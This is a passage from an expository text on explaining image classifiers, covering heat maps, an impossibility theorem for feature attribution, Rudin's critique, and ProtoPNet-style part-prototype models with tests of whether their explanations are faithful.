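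Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test. For each kind of shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For pictures that belonged to the shortcut's class but lacked the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

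Heat maps can therefore contain traces of a shortcut even when the cue is missing from the picture, though people often can't see these traces. The classifier, however, had learned from 70 networks with exactly the same shortcut. An auditor who has one network and doesn't suspect a particular shortcut can't train such a classifier.

In all these studies the researchers made the heat maps in good faith, but people can also make heat maps misleading on purpose.

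### An impossibility theorem

Better heat maps might solve some of these problems, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that there is a limit for one large family of methods. These methods give each feature of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this picture and its output for a baseline, such as a black picture.
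- The method is linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that rise and fall between the baseline and the picture. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory.

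Suppose two models each have a single feature, the brightness of a patch, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the picture. Both give a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 for the picture, so any complete method must report a contribution of 1 for both. In the first model, the score rises steadily with brightness. In the second, it climbs to 2 at a brightness of 0.5 and then falls back to 1 at a brightness of 1. Making the patch slightly brighter than it is in the picture raises the first score and lowers the second, but the explanation is the same for both models.

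Suppose an auditor uses such contributions to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way near this picture. By the theorem, the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there and the chance of ruling it out when it isn't add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding spurious features and to advising people how to change a decision.

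Such an explanation can still be right, because real networks may behave more simply than the ones in the proof, but an auditor can't tell from the explanation whether a particular network does. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, because neither is complete. In the woodpecker example, Grad-CAM's map showed 0.5 for a score of 0.1. Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem partly because it leaves out evidence, which is little reason to trust it more.

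Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they pasted the tag onto the Ferrari.

### When the location isn't enough

A heat map can be accurate and still not help the person looking at it. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied pictures with the classifier's answers, and some groups also saw heat maps. Everyone then guessed the classifier's answers for new pictures without any maps. If a group that had seen heat maps guessed better than the group that had seen only the answers, its members had learned something about the model from the maps.

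More than a thousand people took part, and the result depended on the dataset. Several kinds of heat map helped when the classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. They also helped with leaves from plant families that most people can't tell apart. None of the methods helped with two similar ImageNet classes, which the researchers had chosen to study the classifier's mistakes.

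The difference probably comes from how much the highlighted location reveals. People can guess the rule straight away if the map highlights snow behind a wolf, but if the maps for two similar animals both highlight the face, they still don't know which facial features separate the two. Colin and colleagues also found that standard measures of faithfulness poorly predicted whether a heat map would help people, so a more faithful map of the face might not have solved the problem.

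### Rudin's case for giving them up

Rudin makes a similar point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first might find it convincing, even though there is an equally good map for an absurd label.

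She argues more broadly that post-hoc explanations make it easier to keep using models that nobody should use for serious decisions. She proposes that organisations should not use a black box for such a decision if an interpretable model performs as well. She also proposes a weaker rule, that anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She expects good alternatives to exist in many fields, because many different models can often fit a dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple.

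One objection is that people don't need an explanation if they have good evidence that a model works. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. By the same reasoning, careful testing of a diagnostic model matters more than understanding it.

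The comparison is good, but it is weakest for shortcuts. A network that relies on a hospital's tag will do well in every test that uses pictures from that hospital. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Tests can reveal such faults only if they include pictures where the cue is missing or misleading, and testers need some idea of what the cue might be to choose those pictures.

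Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, say that fully interpretable models for images often need resource-intensive preparation and still reach only modest accuracy. Rudin's main rule bans a black box only when an equally good interpretable model exists, so it doesn't apply to a task if no interpretable model is accurate enough. Her alternative of using interpretable models also assumes that their built-in explanations are faithful, which researchers have to test as well.

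A third reply is that heat maps are useful for debugging even if they aren't good enough to justify decisions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues partly accept this in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), although they are otherwise as critical as Rudin. They want experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of giving users explanations to build trust.

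This seems the best defence of heat maps, and it is compatible with most of Rudin's argument. A developer can treat a heat map as a guess and test it, for example by pasting a tag onto a car and checking whether the classifier's output changes, but a patient who receives a heat map with a diagnosis usually can't test it.

### Explanations in parts, added afterwards

Some post-hoc methods, such as *HOLMES*, which masked the jaguar's parts, name parts instead of colouring regions. *HOLMES* learns to find parts from the network's own features, and masking a single part roughly halved the network's confidence on average. Masking shows which parts the network needs, while two newer methods look for sets of parts that are sufficient on their own.

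Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, wanted to explain a network's decisions about a whole class without asking people to label the parts in every picture. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the picture into small patches of similar colour.
2. Find the most similar picture in a small collection where people have labelled the parts. Match the patches to it using features from several layers of the network, and copy the labels.
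3. Blur most of the picture and search for the smallest sets of patches that keep the class score above 90% of its original value.
4. Replace the patches in each set with the names of their parts, such as head, wing and beak.
5. Choose the set of parts that explains the most pictures in the class, then the one that explains the most of the remaining pictures, and so on.

The method produces a short list of rules, each with the percentage of pictures it covers. For the bird and car datasets, people had to label only 15% of the pictures. In a test on 158 other categories, the method copied the correct label to 84% of the patches on average, with 95% for sports cars and 87% for a type of sailing boat. About one patch in six gets the wrong label, so a rule that mentions the wing may sometimes refer to the tail.

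Rathore and Tadepalli also produced rules about arrangement, such as "head above body". But the method infers arrangement from where the labelled patches are, without moving them to see whether the score changes, so a network that ignores arrangement, as many did in the silhouette experiments, could get the same rules. They left the background out of these rules because they thought it told people little, although this meant the rules covered fewer pictures. But the background is one of the most important things to include for an auditor, since it would contain things like a bird feeder or a patch of water.

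Vasu and colleagues start with pictures where the objects or parts already have labels. They call a set of regions $S$ sufficient for class $y$ if the network still gives at least 95% of the original score when everything else in the picture is blurred:

$$f_y(x_S) \ge 0.95\, f_y(x)$$

Suppose a picture of a woodpecker scores 10, so a sufficient set must score at least 9.5. The head alone scores 8, the tail 6 and the wing 5. The head and wing together score 9.6, the head and tail 9.7, and the wing and tail 7. The two minimal explanations are then "head and wing" and "head and tail", because removing any part from either set would bring its score below 9.5.

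Trying every combination would take too long in a picture with many regions. The algorithm starts with a fully blurred picture, reveals one region at a time and stores every set that reaches the threshold. It extends only the three most promising of the remaining sets, and finally removes any stored set that contains a smaller sufficient one. Vasu and colleagues prove that this finds all the minimal sets if the search is wide enough and revealing another region never lowers the score. The second condition doesn't always hold. In one of their tests, sufficient sets averaged 103% of the complete pictures' scores, so the regions outside them must sometimes have lowered the score.

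A second algorithm combines the explanations of individual pictures into rules for a class, much as the 2025 method does. For the classes "street" and "bedroom", about 20 rules covered roughly 85% of the network's decisions on new pictures. The main rules for "bedroom" were a bed alone, which covered 26% of the pictures, and a bed with a wall, which covered another 25%. A wall alone covered 4%. Almost every indoor scene has walls, so an auditor would want to know what the network was responding to in that 4%. A single heat map would hardly show how common the problem is.

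A third algorithm builds one ordered list of rules for all the classes, and each picture gets the class of the first rule that fits. The table shows how often this list gave the same answer as the network it was meant to explain.

| Network | Scenes, with objects as parts | Objects, with their own parts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74% | 50% |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 76% | 53% |

Vasu and colleagues say the best result, 76%, amounts to explaining about 85% of the network's behaviour, because the network was only about 90% accurate. But a list can also agree with the network's mistakes, so 76% is the fairer figure. The lower results matter more for explanation by parts, because they come from pictures with labels for parts of objects, such as a head or a wheel, while the scenes had labels for whole objects, such as a bed.

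Naming parts avoids some problems with heat maps. Both methods run the real network on many altered pictures, which is close to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They don't divide the score into contributions, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. Randomising the network's weights would almost certainly change the sets of sufficient parts.

The other limits remain. The word "head" gives a location but not whether the network used the head's shape, its colour or a few edges inside it. A shortcut can appear in a rule only if it lies in a region that someone has labelled, so the tag on the horse pictures would appear as "background" at best. The heavily blurred pictures may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Rudin's objection applies directly to the ordered list, because the list is a second model whose predictions differ from the network's on nearly half the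 pictures with labelled parts.

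## ProtoPNet: a bird classifier that decides by comparing parts

ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues' part-prototype network, doesn't need a second model to explain its decisions, because the similarity scores it displays are the same ones it adds up to choose a class. Rudin helped design it, so it is also a test of her claim that an image classifier can be made interpretable, in some forms, without making it less accurate.

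In one of the team's examples, ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head matches a stored example of that species' head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a similarity of 4.392. ProtoPNet multiplies these and its other similarities by weights and adds the results to get a score for the species. It does the same for every other species and picks the one with the highest score.

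### Two hundred species

The photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a common test for classifiers that must tell very similar classes apart. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, lists 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each with a box around the bird, the locations of 15 parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes. According to *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (2011), workers on the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk filtered the pictures and labels. The version in the software library TensorFlow splits the photographs into 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, about 30 of each per species.

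ProtoPNet learns from the species labels alone. Chen and colleagues used the bounding boxes to crop the pictures but ignored the part locations and attributes, so nothing in the training identifies wings. When they call a prototype a "wing", they are describing what they see in the patch.

### Distances, similarities and scores

ProtoPNet uses the convolutional layers of an ordinary network such as VGG-16 as its backbone and adds two small layers. Together, they output the usual 7 × 7 grid, with a feature vector $z$ of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell. A prototype $p$ is a vector of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, for a total of 2,000.

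ProtoPNet compares each prototype with each of the 49 cells by their squared distance:

$$d^2 = \sum_k (z_k - p_k)^2$$

It then turns the distance into a similarity, which is large when the distance is small:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of 0.10, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a perfect match gives 9.21. One very close match can therefore outweigh several mediocre ones.

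For each prototype $j$, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity in the grid, $g_j$. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of these values, with no added constant:

$$s_c = \sum_j w_{c,j}\, g_j$$

Because ProtoPNet takes the maximum, the position of the match doesn't affect the score. A cell beside the tail would count as much as one on the bill if their vectors were the same. ProtoPNet therefore has no explicit way to use the arrangement of parts, which Biederman thought essential to human recognition, though the backbone may encode some of that arrangement in the vectors.

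### A decision worked out by hand

Suppose a small ProtoPNet has only two classes, downy and hairy woodpecker, with one prototype each, and both prototypes show a bill. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector has two numbers. The downy's prototype is (0.9, 0.1) and the hairy's is (0, 1). In a new photograph, the cell over the bird's head has the vector (0.8, 0.4), and every other cell is further from both prototypes. The smallest squared distances are then:

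$$(0.8-0.9)^2+(0.4-0.1)^2=0.1 \qquad (0.8-0)^2+(0.4-1)^2=1$$

A class's own prototype has a weight of 1 and the other class's prototype −0.5. The table shows the whole decision, again with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Points for downy | Points for hairy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downy's bill | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| Hairy's bill | 1 | 0.69 | −0.35 | 0.69 |
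| **Score** | | | **2.05** | **−0.51** |

ProtoPNet labels the bird a downy woodpecker, and rescaling the scores gives a probability of 93%.

An auditor can check the two logarithms, four products and two sums with a pocket calculator, and can also work out what would have changed the label. Without the match between the image and the downy's bill prototype, the downy would score −0.35 and the hairy 0.69, so the label would be hairy. If that match stayed the same, the hairy's prototype would need a squared distance below 0.1 to change the label. ProtoPNet also shows evidence against a class as negative points, whereas Grad-CAM sets it to zero.

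A real table is much longer, since 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes give 400,000 weights. Training pushes most of these towards zero, so a species' own ten prototypes should supply nearly all of its score. An auditor can see how the bird got its "downy" score from the downy woodpecker's ten rows, but also needs the hairy woodpecker's ten rows to see why the label wasn't "hairy".

Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on ProtoPNet, write in *This Looks Better than That* that each step of the model's reasoning can be audited as a visible comparison followed by a product and a sum. The product and the sum can be audited, but the comparison is visible only as two pictures side by side and a number. The table doesn't show how the backbone turned the pixels over the bird's head into (0.8, 0.4). Nauta and Seifert regard this omission as intentional, because showing parts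 is meant to spare people the network's internal calculations.

An auditor therefore can't tell from the 2.40 whether the bill matched because of its shape, colour or texture. *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype models (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), lists this ambiguity among the field's open problems.

### Training in three stages

The calculation is only worth showing if people can recognise what the prototypes represent. Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three repeatable stages, each of which affects what an auditor later sees.

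**Learning the vectors.** ProtoPNet first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The weights in the final sum stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. For one training picture, the quantity to minimise is

$$\text{CrsEnt} + \lambda_1\, d^2_{\text{own}} - \lambda_2\, d^2_{\text{other}}$$

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The cluster cost, $d^2_{\text{own}}$, is the smallest squared distance between any cell and any prototype of the correct class. The separation cost is $-d^2_{\text{other}}$, where $d^2_{\text{other}}$ is the smallest squared distance between any cell and any prototype of another class. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these two terms. If the photograph in the worked example were a training picture of a downy woodpecker, the total would be about $0.07 + 0.1\lambda_1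 - \lambda_2$. Training could lower it by moving the head's vector closer to the downy's prototype or further from the hairy's.

The separation cost encourages prototypes that distinguish one species from another. Male downy and hairy woodpeckers both have a red patch on the head. If a downy prototype stood for that patch, it would also match images of hairy woodpeckers. Those matches would raise the separation cost and, through the weight of −0.5, lower the score for the correct class, hairy woodpecker.

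**Replacing prototypes with training patches.** After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. ProtoPNet therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from the training pictures of the same class. An earlier prototype network by some of the same researchers drew its prototypes with a separate decoder, which failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural images. ProtoPNet can show a real photograph instead, because each prototype is now exactly the vector that the backbone computed for a cell of that photograph.

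To choose which part of the photograph to display, ProtoPNet calculates the prototype's similarity to each of the 49 cells and enlarges the resulting similarity map to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. In a photograph 224 pixels square, this rectangle covers at least 2,500 pixels, about two and a half times the area of one cell. Researchers have since questioned whether the rectangle shows what the vector depended on.

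Replacing the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest scores are far enough apart. The required gap is

$$2m\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, the gap has to be at least 14 points whatever the value of $\delta$. The theorem therefore protects only predictions with a wide margin. For the rest, developers have to measure the accuracy again after the replacement. Willard and colleagues found that it can drop early in training and becomes more stable later.

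**Refitting the weights.** Finally, ProtoPNet adjusts only the weights in the sum, keeping the backbone and prototypes fixed. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of every weight that links a prototype to a class other than its own. The penalty moves these weights from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want the model to rely less on concluding that a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't look like another. If both negative weights in the worked example became zero, the scores would be 2.40 and 0.69. The label would still be "downy", but with a probability of 85% instead of 93%.

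The original procedure discourages negative final weights but does not rule them out, although Elhadri and colleagues describe the weights as always positive. An auditor should therefore check the actual weights before assuming that a match can only raise a species' score.

Some prototypes represent background. Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches most similar to such a prototype usually come from several species, whereas those most similar to a useful prototype come mostly from one. They use this difference to remove background prototypes automatically. The method should work for sky and foliage, which appear behind many birds. It would probably miss background that appears with only one species, which is the kind most likely to become a shortcut. For example, if a feeder appeared only in photographs of downy woodpeckers, all the nearest patches would come from that species.

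### The cost in accuracy

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same backbones and were trained on the same cropped images. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Same backbone without prototypes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
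| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Prototypes improved the two weakest networks and made the other four worse. The largest loss, 3.5 points, is about 200 more mistakes on the 5,794 test pictures. Someone choosing a single model would compare the best network with prototypes, at 80.2%, to the best without, at 82.3%. These results don't support the steep trade-off in DARPA's chart, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

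Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. The combined model still sums similarities, but it has 30 prototypes per species instead of 10. On the Stanford Cars dataset, which has 196 car models, ProtoPNet came within 3 percentage points of the ordinary networks.

All the figures in the table are for photographs cropped to a box that someone had drawn around the bird. When Chen and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on full photographs, the networks' accuracy was 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, four to six points lower than with the same backbones on cropped photographs. A nature reserve's camera would supply full photographs, which also contain more background that a network could use to classify the bird.

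Caltech warns that some of the bird photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a backbone first trained on ImageNet, as ProtoPNet's was, may already have been trained on some of the test pictures. This could make the percentages too high, but it would affect the differences between columns less if both kinds of network were first trained on ImageNet.

Later work suggests that part of the loss in accuracy came from the distance formula and the training settings. Willard and colleagues replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the worked example, the cosine similarities would be 0.94 for the downy's prototype and 0.45 for the hairy's. With all six backbones they tried, cosine similarity tended to give more accurate models. One of their models reached 86.2% on uncropped photographs with only 253 prototypes, little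 more than one per species.

That result doesn't prove that prototypes no longer reduce accuracy, because Willard and colleagues searched systematically for good settings, and ordinary networks might also improve with such a search. But switching to cosine similarity seems to help widely. Moffett, Willard and colleagues report in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that it improved accuracy in five part-prototype designs. An auditor can still multiply each similarity by its weight and add up the results.

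### ProtoTree: the same comparisons as a decision tree

Checking why ProtoPNet chose one species over 199 others can mean going through 2,000 comparisons. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a model with fewer comparisons to check. ProtoTree also compares prototypes with the cells of a grid, but it arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. Each branching point has one prototype, and a picture goes right if the prototype is present and left if it is absent. In one example, a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to "scarlet tanager".

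During training, every picture goes both ways in different proportions. The share that goes right depends on the distance $d$ between the prototype and the nearest cell:

$$P(\text{right}) = e^{-d}$$

With the squared distances from the worked example, $d$ is 0.32 for the downy's prototype and 1 for the hairy's. If a tree checked the downy's prototype first, 73% of the picture would go right there. At the hairy's prototype, 37% of that 73% would go right and 63% left. The endpoint for "downy's bill present, hairy's bill absent" would therefore receive 0.73 × 0.63, or 46% of the picture. Each endpoint stores a probability for every species, and ProtoTree averages these probabilities, weighting each endpoint by the share of the picture it receives.

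After training, Nauta and colleagues remove branches whose endpoints barely favour any species, and replace each remaining prototype with its nearest training patch. About 200 prototypes remain for the 200 species, and accuracy stays at 82.2%. To classify a picture, they can then follow only the path to the endpoint with the largest share, which gives the same label as the full calculation for 99.9% of test pictures. This path has about eight comparisons on average and never more than nine.

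ProtoTree's accuracy of 82.2% is higher than the 79.2% that the ProtoTree paper quotes for ProtoPNet. But ProtoTree used a larger backbone, ResNet-50, first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. ProtoPNet used ResNet-34, first trained on ImageNet. ProtoTree's test pictures were uncropped, however, which made its task harder. The comparison therefore can't show whether the tree itself improved accuracy.

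A path of eight comparisons is much easier to read than a table of 2,000, and a person could print out the whole tree. But if foliage hides the scarlet tanager's chest, the tree may send the picture left at the red-chest prototype, and it will never reach the right endpoint. ProtoPNet adds up its matches, so a good match for the wing could still make up for the hidden chest. It is also harder to check that a part is absent than that it is present, since it may be missing from the photograph only because the bird has turned away.

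Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that the prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes the least clear, probably because each has to divide many species into two groups. Every picture passes through the top of the tree, so the comparisons that affect the most decisions may be the hardest to interpret.

The tree did expose some shortcuts. One prototype showed a green leaf, which separated grey catbirds from black terns because the training photographs usually showed terns against sky or water. An auditor could find this by reading the tree, without suspecting leaves beforehand. Other prototypes were ambiguous. When one matched a photograph of a tree swallow, Nauta and colleagues could not tell whether the match came from the bird's white chest or from a curved branch.

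## Tests of whether ProtoPNet's explanations show the real evidence

Anyone can recompute a ProtoPNet decision from its similarity scores, but the scores explain the decision only if two conditions hold. The patches that the network treats as similar must look alike to a person for the same reasons, and the rectangle drawn on the photograph must surround the pixels that produced the score. Researchers have tested both conditions since 2021, and the original ProtoPNet did poorly.

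### Compressed photographs

Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, which save space by discarding fine detail. Heavy compression leaves faint blocks and smears that people rarely notice. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed the photographs of those species before training ProtoPNet. Compression could also differ between classes by accident in a real dataset if its pictures came from several sources.

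Compression became a shortcut because it showed which half of the species a bird belonged to. Three ProtoPNets with different backbones classified 80% to 82% of the test pictures correctly when those pictures had the same compression, but only 45% to 50% of the original test pictures. The pictures of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the compressed species, where accuracy must have fallen by more than 60 percentage points.

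The explanations didn't reveal that ProtoPNet was using compression as a shortcut. For a compressed picture, it matched a sensible region of the bird to a prototype that looked similar, and gave the match a high similarity score. When Hoffmann and colleagues substituted the original picture, which looks the same to a person, the score dropped sharply and other prototypes often ranked highest. A volunteer who saw two matching heads would have attributed the score to their shape or colour, although much of it came from the compression.

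In this case, the repair reduces accuracy only slightly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained new networks in which every training picture, whatever its species, had a 50% chance of being compressed. These networks were 76% to 78% accurate on the original test pictures, at most two points below normally trained ProtoPNets. Compression still affected the similarities somewhat, but less than before. However, developers have to suspect compression before they can apply this repair, and nothing in the explanations would lead them to suspect it.

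### A head matched to a belly

In the second experiment, which needed no shortcut in the training data, Hoffmann and colleagues started with a correctly classified photo of a bird whose head matched a prototype of a head. They then changed some of the pixels, by amounts too small to see, to make the prototype match somewhere else. The network still gave the right species, but in one example it matched the prototype to the bird's belly, with a higher similarity than it had given the head.

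The researchers took 200 correctly classified pictures and tried to move each picture's five best-matching prototypes. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the pictures with one backbone and in 93% with another.

The result means that a high similarity can't prove that two patches look alike. It doesn't show that ProtoPNet often confuses heads with bellies in ordinary photographs, which don't contain deliberately designed noise. Baniecki and Biecek also warn in *Birds look like cars* (2025) that prototype explanations can mislead.

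Repairing this fault lowers accuracy much more. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two ProtoPNets on pictures with similar noise, which cut the success rate to 34% and 27%. But accuracy on normal pictures fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for one network and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the other.

### How one grid cell can depend on the whole photograph

ProtoPNet places its rectangle by enlarging the 7 × 7 similarity map, as if each cell described only the pixels beneath it. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, those pixels form a square of 32 by 32, about 2% of the picture. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, explain why this is a mistake. The pixels that can affect a cell are its receptive field, which grows with every layer. In VGG-16 it grows like this:

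1. A filter in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels.
2. A filter in the second layer covers 3 × 3 outputs of the first. Each of these depends on 3 × 3 pixels, so the field is now 5 × 5.
3. The network then halves the grid by merging neighbouring cells, which makes the field 6 × 6. Neighbouring cells are now two pixels apart, so the next filter widens the field by four pixels instead of two, to 10 × 10.
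4. Four more halvings follow, and each doubles the amount that later filters add. In the final grid, the field is 212 pixels across.

The receptive fields of cells near the edge extend beyond the image, so the average receptive field covers 52.5% of the image. In most networks used for part-prototype models, the average is 100%.

Enlarging the map also assumes that a cell's vector mainly describes the middle of its field, which training does not guarantee. Suppose the cell above a woodpecker's back gets its high similarity from the bill, which is also in its field. The rectangle will surround empty sky, and an auditor may conclude that the network relies on the background. The opposite error is worse for an audit, because a rectangle around the bill can hide a feeder's contribution to the match. The smooth colours of the enlarged map also make it look more precise, although they come from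 only 49 numbers.

### Testing the pixels inside and outside the rectangle

A pixel in the receptive field may still have almost no effect, so the size of the field doesn't show how wrong the rectangles are in practice. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) measured this by blackening the pixels that a display marked as most important and recording how much of the similarity remained. It compared the original displays of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which passes the similarity back through the network to the pixels, much as layer-wise relevance propagation does with a class score.

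The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained as the blackened area grew from 0% to 2% of the picture. A lower number means the pixels highlighted by the display mattered more. Both models had a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Model | Original display | PRP | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoTree, full photographs | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

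ProtoTree's own display was barely better than choosing pixels at random, and it made the model look more biased than it was. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. Of the patches that ProtoTree displayed for test pictures, 51.9% were background, compared with 0.5% when PRP located them. For ProtoPNet the figures were 8.8% and 8.0%, probably because a cropped photograph has little background for a misplaced rectangle to cover.

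These results cast some doubt on the shortcuts that ProtoTree seemed to expose, such as the green leaf that separated catbirds from terns. If half of the displayed patches are in the wrong place, a picture of the leaf is weak evidence that the model relied on it, though it may well have. To check, an auditor would have to paint out the leaf and see whether the match got weaker.

Xu-Darme and colleagues also found that the area that matters most can be small. With ResNet-50, blackening less than 2% of the picture removed about 80% of the similarity for an average ProtoPNet prototype. With VGG-19, the same drop took about 7% of the picture, although VGG-19 has the smaller receptive field. An auditor therefore can't judge from the receptive field alone how much of a picture a prototype uses.

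PRP is itself a post-hoc heat map, so a model that was meant to explain itself now depends on a separate method to show where its evidence is. PRP also isn't always better than the original display. Carmichael and colleagues started with random noise and restored a picture's pixels in the order of importance that each method gave them. With a ResNet-18 backbone, the original similarity returned after 25% of the pixels were restored in PRP's order, compared with 97% in the original display's order. With ResNet-50, it took all the pixels in PRP's order and 98% in the original display's order.

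Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, approached the problem from the other side. They left the rectangle untouched and altered the rest of the picture in whatever way most weakened the best-matching prototype. If $g$ is the similarity before the change and $\bar g$ the similarity afterwards, the relative loss is

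$$\frac{g-\bar g}{g}$$

A similarity that falls from 4 to 3 has lost 25%. If the rectangle contained all the evidence for the match, the loss would be zero. For ProtoPNet, the loss averaged 23.7%, even though Sacha and colleagues used a larger rectangle than ProtoPNet normally draws. The network's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 68.2%, but this is weaker evidence against the rectangles because the changes to the image could also have damaged parts of the bird that other prototypes relied on.

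Sacha and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes, so 23.7% is closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary background change. The worst case is still useful to an auditor who wants to rule out hidden evidence.

### Training the network to stay inside the rectangle

Sacha and colleagues also tried to make the rectangles more accurate by changing the training. They covered random regions of the training pictures with grey or noise, so that the network couldn't depend on the whole scene being visible. They also passed each picture through the network a second time with everything hidden except a prototype's most active region, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps.

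Together these steps cut ProtoPNet's loss of similarity from 23.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 76.5%. Covering random regions alone cut the loss to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The second pass added about 40% to the training time. The method worked less well for ProtoPool, a later design that shares prototypes between species. ProtoPool's loss fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%.

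A rectangle that passes this test is better evidence of which part of the image the network used. It doesn't establish which features of that part affected its output, since compression, for example, also affects the pixels inside the rectangle.

### PixPNet: a smaller receptive field

Carmichael and colleagues instead changed the architecture. Their model, PixPNet, takes its grid from a network with a limited receptive field, often by stopping at an earlier layer. It displays the exact receptive field of the matching cell, so pixels outside that region can't have affected the match. PixPNet also drops the weights in the final sum, so a species' score is the total of its own ten similarities.

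The table shows some of the versions they tested on uncropped bird photographs.

| Average receptive field, as a share of the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9.7% | 75.3% |
| 22.8% | 77.1% |
| 52.5% | 79.8% |
| 70.4% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 81.8% |

The backbones also differ, so field size may not explain the whole trend. If it does, accuracy falls by about six points when a cell can depend on only a tenth of the picture instead of all of it. PixPNet with the smaller field is still about as accurate as ProtoPNet at its best on full photographs (75.7%), although PixPNet uses cosine similarity, which tends to help.

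For the model with the 9.7% field, restoring 13% of the pixels in PixPNet's order was enough to recover the original similarity, compared with 84% in the enlarged map's order. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only model of its kind that truly localises to object parts. This fairly describes the version with the smallest field in the table, whose regions are roughly 70 pixels square, but in the version with the 100% field, the entire photograph can affect a match.

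Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's published code lets accuracy on the test pictures influence training, and that its successors' code has no separate validation set either. The published accuracy of these models may therefore be somewhat too high. PixPNet's training used a separate validation set.

### Whether a prototype keeps to one part

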